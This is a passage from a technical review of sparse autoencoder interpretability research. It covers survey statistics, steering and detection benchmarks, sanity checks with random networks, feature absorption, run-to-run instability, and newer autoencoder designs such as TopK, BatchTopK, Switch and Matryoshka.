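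Researchers can't use NDIF to study closed models such as Claude, and it is much better suited to testing a finished autoencoder than to training a new one. Collecting activations from the middle of Llama 3.1 405B for 4 billion tokens, the number used to train the narrowest Gemma Scope autoencoders, would take about 150 A100-days before any training began. By 2021, researchers at Anthropic had an internal tool for inspecting large models remotely, though each user needed a separate copy of the model. Academics got something comparable about three years later.

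### What 138 autoencoder studies did

The most useful figures on autoencoders come from the survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues at the University of Luxembourg. They searched scholarly databases and conference proceedings up to 12 October 2026, found 194 distinct candidate studies and kept 138. They then labelled what each study contributed to the design of autoencoders and what it used autoencoders for.

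Most of the labels concern existing autoencoders. In studies that used or compared them, Lamsiyah and colleagues labelled 64 contributions as describing features and 55 as editing a model's behaviour or building a system. Only 8 contributions change the sparsity rule, which determines how many latents can be active at once and how strongly.

One study can have several labels. For example, a paper that finds a latent for refusals, describes it and then steers with it counts towards both the 64 and the 55. Another 18 labels are for prediction and 7 are for tracing computations with existing autoencoders, so there are 144 labels in total, more than the number of studies.

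Comparing 64 with 8 also makes design work look rarer than it is, because another 22 labels cover changes to how latents are organised and 10 cover changes to the training data or objective. Lamsiyah and colleagues separately gave each study one main topic, and those figures do add up to 138. Autoencoder design is the main topic of 28 studies, or about a fifth. It is the main topic of 5 of the 18 studies from 2024, 12 of the 53 from 2025 and 10 of the 66 from 2026.

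The falling share could mean that researchers moved from building autoencoders to using them as more were released. That would fit the access explanation, but the evidence is weak. Lamsiyah and colleagues chose studies for a critical survey, not as a representative sample, and they warn that their counts don't measure how common each kind of work is in the field. It is also unclear how many of the studies used a public release, because the survey's label for existing autoencoders might include ones that a group trained itself by a standard recipe.

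The survey comes with a public register of the studies. The register has fields for the language model, the position in the model and the autoencoder, so it should be possible to count studies by model wherever those fields are filled in. The survey does not list a field for authors' affiliations, so anyone comparing universities with companies would have to collect those from the papers.

### When many papers share a release

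Some layers are much easier to study than others. A group studying how an autoencoder's width affects a result can compare seven widths from Gemma Scope, from 16,384 to 1,048,576 latents, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B or layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Every other layer of those models has only two widths, or three at most. Independent groups could therefore easily end up studying the same two layers.

Official advice and teaching materials can also steer researchers toward particular models and autoencoders. Google DeepMind recommends that most people looking for latents in Gemma Scope 2 start with autoencoders of about 262,000 latents, at one of the four layers that have extra versions. It also said that ARENA, a training course for people entering AI safety, would switch its exercises from the first Gemma Scope to the second. Newcomers therefore learn on the models that already have the most autoencoders.

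Gemma 2 2B appears repeatedly in the studies that Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss. Researchers used it to test a new sparsity rule and a more exact way of computing latent values, and to analyze how models classify sentiment. AxBench, a Stanford-led comparison of steering methods, used the Gemma Scope autoencoders. These examples fit the expected pattern, but they are not a count of papers.

That matters more because Gemma 2 is atypical in at least one respect. In many language models, a few entries in the activation take enormous values on certain tokens. At the University of Chicago, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained autoencoders on ten models for *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. Because of these values, between 70% and 99.9% of the variation in middle-layer activations lay along a single direction.

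An autoencoder can rebuild that direction from many different combinations of latents, and each training run tends to produce a different one. The latents involved look very important because removing any of them disrupts the combination and makes the model's predictions worse. In GPT-2, an open model from 2019, an average of 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

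The result reversed in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, the two models with the least variation along this direction. There, 87% and 92% of the most important latents recurred. A researcher who worked only on Gemma 2 would therefore conclude that the most important latents are unusually reliable, which is the opposite of what GPT-2 alone would suggest. The result also depends on the kind of autoencoder. With the older design, which penalises large latent values, at least 95% of the most important latents recurred in each of the eight models that Delisle and Tan tested.

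The same direction distorts a standard measure of quality, the share of variation that an autoencoder fails to explain. If the direction holds a share $w$ of the variation and the autoencoder rebuilds it almost perfectly, then

$$\text{error on everything else} \approx \frac{\text{reported error}}{1-w}.$$

For Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan's autoencoders explained 99.96% of the variation overall but left 33% of the variation outside the main direction unexplained. The problem is much milder in Gemma Scope 2, where the error outside the main direction is about 2.1 times the overall error, but researchers who rely on the overall figure for that release will still underestimate the error in each paper. Users can get a more reliable ranking by leaving out latents that line up with the main direction. To get the better reconstructions that Delisle and Tan achieved, users would have to train a new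 autoencoder, which they were trying to avoid.

Another flaw that can affect everyone who uses a released autoencoder is absorption, in which a specialised latent activates in place of a general one on some inputs. For example, a latent for animals might not activate on the word "snake" because a separate snake latent already represents that information. Anyone using the autoencoder could then wrongly conclude that the model hadn't detected an animal. Google DeepMind trained Gemma Scope 2 differently to reduce absorption, but this doesn't correct papers that relied on the first release.

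A change of model can affect other kinds of interpretability research too. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compares three types of circuit (groups of components that together do a job) across six models, focusing on attention heads, which move information between tokens. In models whose heads share some components to save computing, each circuit was concentrated in one or two heads, and disabling those heads broke it cleanly. In models with the older design, without this sharing, circuits were more spread out and harder to disrupt. GPT-2 and Pythia have the older design, while Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 have the newer one. Some findings may therefore have become cleaner when researchers switched to newer models, even if their methods were no better.

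Sharing autoencoders makes results much easier to compare. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) provides eight tests and results for more than 200 autoencoders, which anyone can compare on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring latents. Two groups that use the same release can also check each other's claims about a particular latent, identified by its number, which is often impossible if each group has trained its own autoencoder.

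Released autoencoders are less helpful for finding out whether another training run would produce the same latents. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) uses public autoencoders for part of its evidence, but for repeated runs it uses autoencoders trained for the study on the tiny Pythia-70M, with eight runs per configuration. Gemma Scope 2 includes some repeats from different random starting points, but for only one combination of width and sparsity in each set that has them.

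### Why authors choose small models

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suspected that engineering and infrastructure were keeping researchers on small models. That is plausible, but researchers could also have other reasons, and a count of papers can't show which ones applied. Orgad and colleagues criticize simplified research but accept that small models are valuable for controlled experiments. A student might choose Gemma 2 2B because it takes little computing power to run, because Gemma Scope covers it, or because an earlier paper used it and reviewers will expect a comparison.

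University researchers sometimes study large models. Delisle and Tan included Llama-3.1-70B as one of their ten models, and kept the work manageable by using only 5 million tokens of text and fairly narrow autoencoders. They were studying reproducibility and standard measures, so they didn't need the billions of tokens used for Gemma Scope.

Counts of published papers leave out projects that researchers abandoned or never started. A student who drops a plan for a million-latent autoencoder for lack of GPUs will probably publish something else. The count will include that paper but not the reason the student changed projects, so the effect of limited computing could be larger than the counts suggest.

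Knowing who changed models after each release would be more informative. If researchers at frontier companies, who can train their own autoencoders, switched to Gemma 2 or Qwen3 as quickly as academics did, convenience or fashion would explain the change better than a lack of resources would.

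## University experiments that tested whether autoencoders work

Between 2024 and 2026, small teams published experiments that cast doubt on sparse autoencoders. The teams mostly used open models with 9 billion parameters or fewer, and several trained no autoencoders of their own. Some experiments tested whether autoencoders beat simpler tools at practical tasks. Others checked whether the usual quality scores are reliable, or whether a latent covers the concept in its label.

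### Steering against simpler methods

The best-known of these experiments is *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a steering benchmark from a team mostly at Stanford. It compared Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope autoencoders with various other methods at two layers each of the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The team took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's descriptions of the autoencoders' latents, so each concept had a latent that supposedly represented it.

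Most of the rival methods learn from labelled examples. Wu and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini write passages containing each concept, and used Gemma's ordinary answers to other instructions as counterexamples. Each concept had 144 training examples, which cost less than $0.00006 each, or under one cent per concept.

The simplest of these methods is difference-in-means. It takes the average activation over passages with the concept, $\mu_+$, and the average over passages without it, $\mu_-$, and uses the direction

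$$w = \mu_+ - \mu_-.$$

If a passage's activations point strongly along the direction $w$, the passage probably contains the concept, and adding a multiple of $w$ while the model writes should push the text towards that concept. Wu and colleagues used autoencoder latents in much the same way, except that the latents' directions came from training without labels.

For detection, the score is the chance that a method ranks a random passage with the concept above a random one without it, so guessing gets 0.5. For steering, Gemma answered ten instructions per concept, and another language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept ($c$), followed the instruction ($i$) and read fluently ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

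$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}.$$

An answer with full marks on two grades and a 1 on the third scores 1.5 overall. A zero on any grade makes the overall score zero, so a fluent answer that ignores the concept scores zero, as does an unintelligible answer on the right subject. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, chose the one that scored best on half the instructions, and reported its score on the other half.

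| Method | Detection | Steering, Gemma 2 2B | Steering, Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.93 | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning that edits activations) | – | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning with small weight corrections) | – | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 (Wu and colleagues' new method) | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.94 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Autoencoder latent | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
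| Linear probe | 0.94 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The autoencoders did badly at both tasks. At detection, even a classifier that only counted words scored 0.91. At steering, the latents beat the linear probe but lost narrowly to difference-in-means, which won 58.7% of the concept-by-concept comparisons, with ties counted as half. Prompting was far ahead, and its lead grew with the size of the model.

Limited computing had only a minor effect on the study by Wu and colleagues. Citing limited resources, they tested full fine-tuning on only 20 concepts and one model, the 2B. Their dependence on released autoencoders limited the study more. Google DeepMind had published autoencoders for Gemma 2 27B, but nobody had published a list of descriptions for them, so the study tested no model larger than 9B. For the 2B chat model, Wu and colleagues had to use autoencoders trained on the version without chat training.

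The descriptions were also weak. A language model had written them, and Wu and colleagues noted that such descriptions tend to capture individual words and miss broader ideas. They acknowledged that this explained at least part of the autoencoders' poor results.

### Choosing better latents

Wu and colleagues had partly tested whether bad descriptions explained the poor results. They ignored the published descriptions and used the labelled examples to find the latent that best separated passages with and without each concept. The average detection score rose from 0.70 to 0.92, close to the best methods, but the steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.157. Bad descriptions therefore seem to explain most of the failure at detection. They don't explain the failure at steering, because a latent that detects a concept may do little to make the model produce it.

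Later in 2025, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov argued that autoencoders are good for steering if researchers select the right latents, and proposed an "output score" to help find them. In *Steering LLMs?* (2026), Jørgensen and Hansen of the Technical University of Denmark combined this score with human labels. These were the tags that users put on their posts at Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. A post about Major League Baseball might have the tags "baseball" and "mlb".

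Jørgensen and Hansen used posts from 11 forums and Gemma Scope autoencoders with about 131,000 latents, at two layers of Gemma 2 9B. For each latent, they calculated the share of a post's tokens on which it was active, and counted the latent as predicting a given tag if that share exceeded a threshold. They then scored each pairing of latent and tag on how many predictions were right and how many tagged posts the latent identified. They discarded tags that had too few posts and latents that had low output scores, and kept the 50 best pairs from each forum.

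On the AxBench steering test, the latents from several forums scored about as well as LoRA but below prompting. For most forums, the whole experiment ran within 24 hours on one H100 machine. Jørgensen and Hansen had developed the code on an RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, which could handle some forums by itself.

However, the comparison with LoRA favours Jørgensen and Hansen's method. LoRA's score came from Wu and colleagues' original concepts, while Jørgensen and Hansen steered towards well-represented topics that their own procedure had picked out. Prompting also scored better on these topics than on Neuronpedia's descriptions, which suggests that the topics were easier. LoRA is also a weak baseline on Gemma 2 9B, where it scored 0.59, compared with 0.77 for LoReFT and 1.07 for prompting.

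Easier topics are probably not the whole explanation. The chosen latents steered better than random ones even when both kept their original descriptions, so selection helped without new labels. On the grade for including the concept, the chosen latents came close to prompting, while random latents with Neuronpedia's descriptions scored well below it. Most of the chosen latents' remaining gap to prompting must therefore come from fluency and following instructions. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with latents as "controlled damage".

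Neuronpedia had descriptions mainly for autoencoders that let many latents be active at once, but *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* had suggested that sparser ones might steer better. Jørgensen and Hansen also tried both kinds and found little difference, so sparsity didn't explain the autoencoders' poor results. Leaving out the output score didn't hurt performance much.

Using labels changes what an experiment tests. Autoencoders appealed to researchers partly because they need no labels and might reveal concepts that nobody had thought to look for. Someone who already has labelled examples of baseball posts can compute a difference-in-means direction from them without an autoencoder. Selecting latents by how well they fit a tag also changes what the experiment tests. Wu and colleagues began with a concept and needed a latent for it, as a user with a particular aim would.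 Jørgensen and Hansen began with 131,000 latents and kept those that fitted some tag unusually well. They showed that good steering directions exist in the autoencoder, but a user who wants to steer towards a different concept may not find one.

A fairer test would give every method the same labels and tuning effort, as Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend. The Stanford variant that used labelled examples to choose latents came close to this, and difference-in-means still performed better. Jørgensen and Hansen did not run difference-in-means on their own topics, so it is unclear whether their better selection would reverse that result. An MIT-led study of probing also found that the autoencoders' apparent advantage in detection shrank when they were compared with stronger baselines.

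### Autoencoders for networks that have learned nothing

Autoencoders could also be useful just for understanding a model, not only for steering it. The usual evidence that they help with this is an automated interpretability score. A language model reads texts that activate a latent and writes a description, then a language model uses the description to predict where the latent is active. If the predictions are accurate, the latent seems to mean something.

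Heap, Lawson and colleagues at the University of Bristol (2025) tested sparse autoencoders on networks with random parameters in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the parameters with random numbers that had the same average and spread. In another version, they randomised everything except the trained embeddings, the table that turns each token into its starting activation. They also used the parameters that Pythia's developers had saved before training began.

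They trained autoencoders on each version, using 100 million tokens and 64 times as many latents as the activation has numbers. The autoencoders used the TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of latents active on each token, in this case 32. As a control, they gave every occurrence of a word a new random embedding, so an autoencoder had nothing consistent to find. The control scored near chance. The trained and random networks both scored far higher, and their scores were similar in many settings.

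A little algebra suggests how a random network could produce interpretable latents. Suppose the input is already a sparse combination of directions, $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and only a few entries of $z$ are non-zero. Multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z.$$

The directions have changed, but the same few entries of $z$ are active. An autoencoder can therefore recover simple facts about the input from a network that does nothing useful with them. Real networks do more than multiply, and toy experiments by Heap and colleagues suggested that random networks might also make activations sparser. They did not determine which effect matters more.

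The latents did differ in kind. In the random 6.9-billion-parameter networks, one latent responded to the word "tasks" and another to "small". In the trained network, one responded to phrases about economic development. Heap and colleagues measured this difference by how a latent's activation spreads over tokens. If token $t$ accounts for a share $p_t$ of it, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t,$$

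which is zero for a latent that responds to a single token. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers. In random ones it stayed low. Some latents in the trained model responded to many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions, which was not the pattern in the random networks.

So a high average interpretability score doesn't show that an autoencoder has found anything the model learned. But the experiment doesn't rule out that many latents in trained models represent learned concepts, and Heap and colleagues say they aren't claiming otherwise. They also cite an earlier study of chess-playing models, in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Words carry meaning before a model processes them, which may make interpretable latents unusually easy to find in language.

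Testing larger models made the criticism stronger. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had tried a similar control on one-layer models in 2023, and the score separated trained from random networks well. Heap and colleagues also found lower scores for random networks at 70 million parameters, but the gap narrowed as the models grew.

The larger test still required only modest computing. It needed about 40 autoencoders for the 6.9-billion-parameter model, one for each of eight layers in five versions of the network. By the same arithmetic as for Gemma Scope, training them would take five to six A100-days with efficient code, or perhaps two to four times as much in practice.

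### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. One version froze the decoder, which holds the latents' directions, at random starting values and trained the rest. Another froze the encoder's weights, which largely determine what activates each latent. A "soft-frozen" version let the decoder's directions move, but kept their cosine similarity with the starting directions at 0.8 or higher. Three of the six authors list HSE University in Russia along with another organisation, and the team reports no specific funding beyond its institutions.

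They trained these on 500 million tokens, at two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama 3 8B, in about 12 hours each on one A100. Two of their tests came from SAEBench. One detects a concept, such as the sentiment of a review, from a single latent. The other edits facts, for example by moving Paris to Japan without changing the language that people there speak. These are the results at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B for a design called BatchTopK, with an average of 160 latents active per token:

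| Version | Variation explained | Detecting a concept | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The interpretability scores were also close, at 0.90 for full training and 0.88 for the soft-frozen decoder. Korznikov and colleagues overstate these results when they say that the random baselines "match" trained autoencoders. Their headline figures of 0.69 for detection and 0.73 for editing come from different baselines, and neither baseline did as well as full training on both tests. In their significance tests, which used three runs of each version, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction, 21 of 30 for detection and 20 of 30 for editing.

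The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. Each of its directions can take the form

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,v,$$

where $r$ is the random starting direction and $v$ is any direction at right angles to it. Training can choose $v$. If $v$ is the direction of a real concept, the latent has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with that concept, compared with a typical 0.02 for a random direction among the 2,304 numbers of a Gemma 2 2B activation. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such latents have almost no chance of matching a given concept, but they define a match as a similarity of at least 0.8. A latent at 0.6 can still carry plenty of information.

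The fully frozen decoder is a more convincing control because its directions can't change during training. It was much worse at reconstructing activations and worse at editing facts, but it came within three points of full training at detecting concepts. With 73,728 latents to choose from, some will line up with a simple concept by chance. A detection score of about 0.7 from the best latent is therefore weak evidence that training found the concept.

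None of these tests can show whether a latent matches one of a real model's true features, because nobody knows what those features are. Korznikov and colleagues therefore also made artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave the autoencoders 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones. In the more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about 6% of samples and the rarest in about three in a million. Four autoencoder designs each explained 71% of the variation, but TopK recovered only 43% of the true features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%.

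This count treats rare and common features alike. In the experiment's distribution, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. The autoencoders had therefore learned more of what was usually present than the 7% to 9% figure suggests, though they would still be a poor way to look for rare behaviour.

The result also depends heavily on the set-up. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, while BatchTopK recovered 3 out of 3,200. In another synthetic experiment, described by Lamsiyah and colleagues, TopK's recovery fell from 98.4% to 23.4% when the number of active latents rose from 20 to 50. Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data would only make the task harder, but it might not, because 20 features in 100 dimensions are more crowded than 160 latents in 2,304. Even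 this artificial test, though, shows that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right features.

The random baselines took more computing than any single autoencoder. If each repeat was a separate run, the comparisons used in the significance tests alone took 108 runs of about 12 hours each, or 54 A100-days, which is about two weeks on four A100s.

### Latents that miss part of their concept

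A latent can have an accurate description and still stay inactive on some texts that fit that description. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this failure absorption in *A is for Absorption* and traced it to the way autoencoders are trained. The project came out of the research programme LASR Labs, and one lead author was also at University College London.

Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 if the token starts with S, and the second is 1 if the token is "short". The word "snake" gives (1, 0). The word "short" gives (1, 1), because it also starts with S. Ideally, the autoencoder would learn a latent A with the direction (1, 0), meaning "starts with S", and a latent B with the direction (0, 1), meaning "short". Both latents would then have a value of 1 on "short", so at a penalty rate of 0.1 the sparsity penalty would be 0.2.

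B's direction could instead be (0.71, 0.71), which still has length one but combines the two concepts. B can then rebuild "short" without A, at a value of 1.41 and a penalty of only 0.141. To keep A inactive on "short", the encoder can subtract the second number from the first, which gives 1 for "snake" and 0 for "short". Both solutions rebuild both words perfectly, so training favours this one for its smaller penalty, even though the latent for "starts with S" stays inactive on "short".

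Chanin and colleagues studied feature absorption, in which a latent for a general feature stays inactive on some inputs because a more specific latent represents that feature instead. They proved that absorption lowers the loss whenever one feature appears only together with a more general one, and reproduced it in a toy autoencoder with four latents. They then looked for it in Gemma Scope, where a layer 3 latent for Gemma 2 2B, number 6510, seemed to represent words starting with S but was inactive on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", was active instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as closely aligned with "starts with S" as latent 6510's, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount to the "starts with S" direction.

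To check that the model relied on this, the researchers switched latents off while Gemma named the first letter of "short". Switching off latent 1085 had by far the largest effect. After they removed the "starts with S" part of its direction, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. So a latent that appeared to be about one word also carried information about that word's first letter.

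"A is for Absorption" found absorption in every autoencoder it tested, including hundreds of released ones. Absorption was more common in wider and sparser autoencoders, and no setting of width or sparsity removed it. The paper's method worked only up to layer 17, because by then Gemma has moved the information about the first letter to a later token. Its criteria for counting absorption were strict, so the true rate is probably higher.

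Chanin and colleagues trained only a few autoencoders of other designs, citing "compute constraints." They didn't think this mattered much, since they needed only to show that absorption also happens in those designs. Their main evidence came from autoencoders that Google DeepMind had already trained.

First letters are an artificial subject, but everyone agrees on the right answer. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, found a way to look for gaps in latents of any kind. They showed a language model texts that activated a latent, had it write ten similar texts, and counted how many of those activated the latent.

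In a Gemma Scope autoencoder with a million latents, researchers studied 1,347 latents with interpretability scores of at least 0.9. Most activated reliably on new texts, but 82 activated on half of them or fewer, including 23 that activated on a fifth or fewer. People who compared the texts without knowing their source judged that 79% of those that failed to activate a latent were indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of those that did activate it. Latents in wider autoencoders were less reliable on average. However, the study's filtering excluded 79% of the latents at the largest width, mostly because they were too rare or depended on longer stretches of text.

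Of the three authors, one was at a school, one was at Stanford and one was independent. They tested 29 autoencoders of various widths. By the earlier calculation, training a single autoencoder with a million latents would have taken about 47 A100-days, so they could run these tests only because Google DeepMind had released the autoencoders.

### Different runs, different latents

Training starts from random values set by a number called the seed. If an autoencoder finds the concepts a model really uses, changing the seed should make little difference. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that it makes a large difference. For an autoencoder with 131,000 latents on part of Llama 3 8B, the two runs they compared shared only 30% of their features. They saw the same problem in three language models, two datasets and several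 autoencoder designs. Paulo and Belrose worked at the nonprofit EleutherAI, not a university, but a student could run the basic test, since comparing two seeds at 12 hours per run takes one A100 a day.

The older design, which penalises large latent values, was more stable than TopK, even at the same sparsity. Researchers who choose a design by its reconstruction error may therefore get less repeatable latents. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an autoencoder's latents usefully divide up a model's activations but are not a complete list of the features the model uses.

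Even when individual latents don't match between runs, groups of them can cover the same space. For example, two latents might describe positions on a map using north and east in one run, and north-east and north-west in another. The directions differ, but either pair can describe any position on the map. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues found evidence of this in a larger study. Many unstable latents belonged to small groups that covered the same space in each run.

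The same study found that stable latents contributed most to reconstructing activations and preserving the model's predictions. Unstable latents mattered little individually and mostly responded to rare surface details of the text. That makes the 30% figure less alarming, because the missing 70% may be less important. But in the GPT-2 autoencoders that Delisle and Tan trained, the most important latents recurred less often than latents chosen at random. A group would therefore need to check its own model before assuming its important latents are stable.

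Song and colleagues have called for researchers to routinely measure consistency between runs. This would catch claims that depend on a single random seed, but Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a latent can recur without representing what its label suggests. For example, a latent for the word "tasks" might recur in every autoencoder trained on a random network.

### Whether larger models would change the results

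None of these tests needed a frontier model. Absorption follows from the sparsity penalty and gets worse in wider autoencoders, so companies' autoencoders are unlikely to avoid it unless the companies change the method. The interpretability score became less informative as Pythia grew. In the steering benchmark, moving from 2 to 9 billion parameters greatly improved the results of prompting but barely improved those of the autoencoders. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, but prompting is likely to be even harder to beat on a more capable model.

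The steering results are the least likely to hold at larger scale, because they depend on the quality of the latents and their descriptions as well as on the language model. A company could train a wider autoencoder on its own chat data and spend far more on describing the latents. The improvements in Denmark show that better selection of latents can matter a lot. Wu and colleagues measured what a user could do with Gemma Scope and Neuronpedia at the start of 2025, which is a narrower finding than their subtitle, "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders", suggests.

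Using small models is a more serious limitation when the models may not have the concept being studied. Baseball and first letters are convenient test concepts because anyone can check the answer. Deception over a long task is harder to label and may barely exist in a model with 2 billion parameters. An autoencoder could fail on easy topics, where prompting works well, and still be useful for finding something that nobody knew to ask the model about. These experiments didn't test that kind of discovery, which would be hard to score even with a bigger model.

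## New autoencoder designs and new uses from universities

Researchers responded to the failures of sparse autoencoders by redesigning them and looking for more suitable uses. The SAEBench paper by Karvonen and colleagues lists ten proposed improvements to the basic design, all from 2024. Google DeepMind and OpenAI produced three, and most of the others came from universities, mentoring programmes and independent researchers.

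### Deciding which latents are active

The simplest difference between designs is the rule that turns the encoder's scores for the latents into a short list of active ones.

The original design's sparsity penalty is called an L1 penalty. If the latents' directions are at right angles, the value with the lowest loss is

$$c = \max(0,\; s - \alpha/2),$$

where $s$ is the score and $\alpha$ the penalty rate. Small scores become zero, but large ones shrink too.

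TopK keeps the $K$ highest scores for each token and sets the rest to zero. It needs no penalty, but it gives a comma as many latents as a technical term. BatchTopK keeps the highest scores across a whole batch of tokens, so $K$ is only the average number of latents per token. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent and leaves any score above it unchanged. Its penalty counts the active latents instead of adding up their values, so it doesn't push those values toward zero.

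Suppose an autoencoder has four latents and a batch has two tokens. The L1 penalty rate is 1, $K$ is 2, and the JumpReLU thresholds are 2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5.

| Rule | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| Scores before any rule | 3.0, 1.6, 1.1, −0.5 | 1.3, 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 |
| L1 penalty | 2.5, 1.1, 0.6, 0 | 0.8, 0.1, 0, 0 |
| TopK | 3.0, 1.6, 0, 0 | 1.3, 0.6, 0, 0 |
| BatchTopK | 3.0, 1.6, 1.1, 0 | 1.3, 0, 0, 0 |
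| JumpReLU | 3.0, 1.6, 1.1, 0 | 0, 0.6, 0, 0 |

BatchTopK can give one token three latents and another only one. After training, it switches to a single fixed threshold, so a text's latents don't depend on what else is in the batch.

Companies introduced most of these rules to language-model research. Anthropic used the L1 penalty, as did Cunningham and colleagues, who worked outside the companies. OpenAI adapted TopK from a 2013 idea and used it on GPT-4. Google DeepMind developed JumpReLU and used it for Gemma Scope. BatchTopK came from a small team that included Neel Nanda, who also worked on Gemma Scope. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that BatchTopK reconstructs activations better than TopK, but that comparisons with JumpReLU give mixed results on how well the language model still predicts text.

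### Switch: routing between small autoencoders

Most latents in a wide autoencoder are inactive on any given token, and OpenAI had found ways to skip much of the wasted calculation. But the encoder still had to compare each activation with every latent. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, by Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024) at MIT and Oxford, avoided most of these comparisons by dividing the latents among several small autoencoders, or "experts", and training a router to send each activation to one of them. With $N$ experts, training takes about $12\,dM/N$ operations per token instead of $12\,dM$. If 24,576 latents are divided among eight experts, the encoder compares each activation with only 3,072. An extra term in the loss encourages the router to use all the experts equally.

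The main experiments on Switch autoencoders used one layer of GPT-2 small and about 820 million tokens. Switch autoencoders often matched TopK's reconstruction error with roughly a tenth of the computing. With the same number of latents, they did slightly worse than TopK, partly because different experts had to learn the same common features. Between 5% and 10% of their latents had a near-duplicate, compared with none for TopK. On Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and eight experts, the Switch design explained 95.5% of the variation, compared with 96.1% for TopK.

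Mudide and colleagues did not test steering or other downstream tasks, and they acknowledged that duplicate latents might cause problems in such tasks. They expected the design to be most useful for very large training runs on large clusters, where each expert could have its own GPU. The university team had therefore found a way to reduce computing, but it would mainly benefit companies. The team could show that the method worked on a small model, but few academics would train an autoencoder wide enough to need it.

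### Matryoshka: nested dictionaries

To reduce absorption, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, nested groups of latents like Russian dolls. In their main experiment, the smallest group had 2,048 latents, the next had those plus 4,096 more, and the fifth had all 65,536. Each group has to rebuild the activation without help from latents outside it, so the loss adds up the errors of all the groups:

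$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|_2^2,$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents.

The earlier example of absorption shows why this helps. The word "short" had the activation (1, 1), and the latent for "starts with S" had the direction (1, 0). Using a single "short" latent to represent both features reduced the sparsity penalty by 0.059. Now suppose the smallest group contains the "starts with S" latent but not the "short" latent. The group's squared error on "short" is 1 if "starts with S" is active and 2 if it is inactive, because the group then rebuilds nothing. Absorption therefore adds 1 to this group's error, far more than the 0.059 it takes off the sparsity penalty.

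Bussmann and colleagues trained autoencoders on 500 million tokens at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. With an average of 40 active latents, their Matryoshka design had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK. It needed an average of one latent to represent each first letter, while BatchTopK needed three. Matryoshka had modest drawbacks, explaining 70% of the variation compared with 72% for BatchTopK, and taking about 50% longer to train.

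Google DeepMind soon adopted the design for Gemma Scope 2, and *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) applies it to a medical model. The design is not really a university invention, though, because Nanda again co-authored the original paper and the funding came from Lightspeed Grants and AI Safety Support.

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting doesn't guarantee the same important features in every training run, and proposes a further modification to make them more consistent between runs.

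### Temporal autoencoders: using the order of words

Ordinary autoencoders treat each token separately, even though neighbouring words usually concern the same subject. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, argued that this is why so many latents represent trivial things, such as the word "The" at the start of a sentence. The Harvard team reserved 20% of the latents for lasting content, such as the topic of a passage, and left the rest for local details, such as grammar. A new term in the loss rewards the first group for having similar values on adjacent tokens and different values on tokens from other texts. Without the second condition, those latents could meet the first by having the same values on every token.

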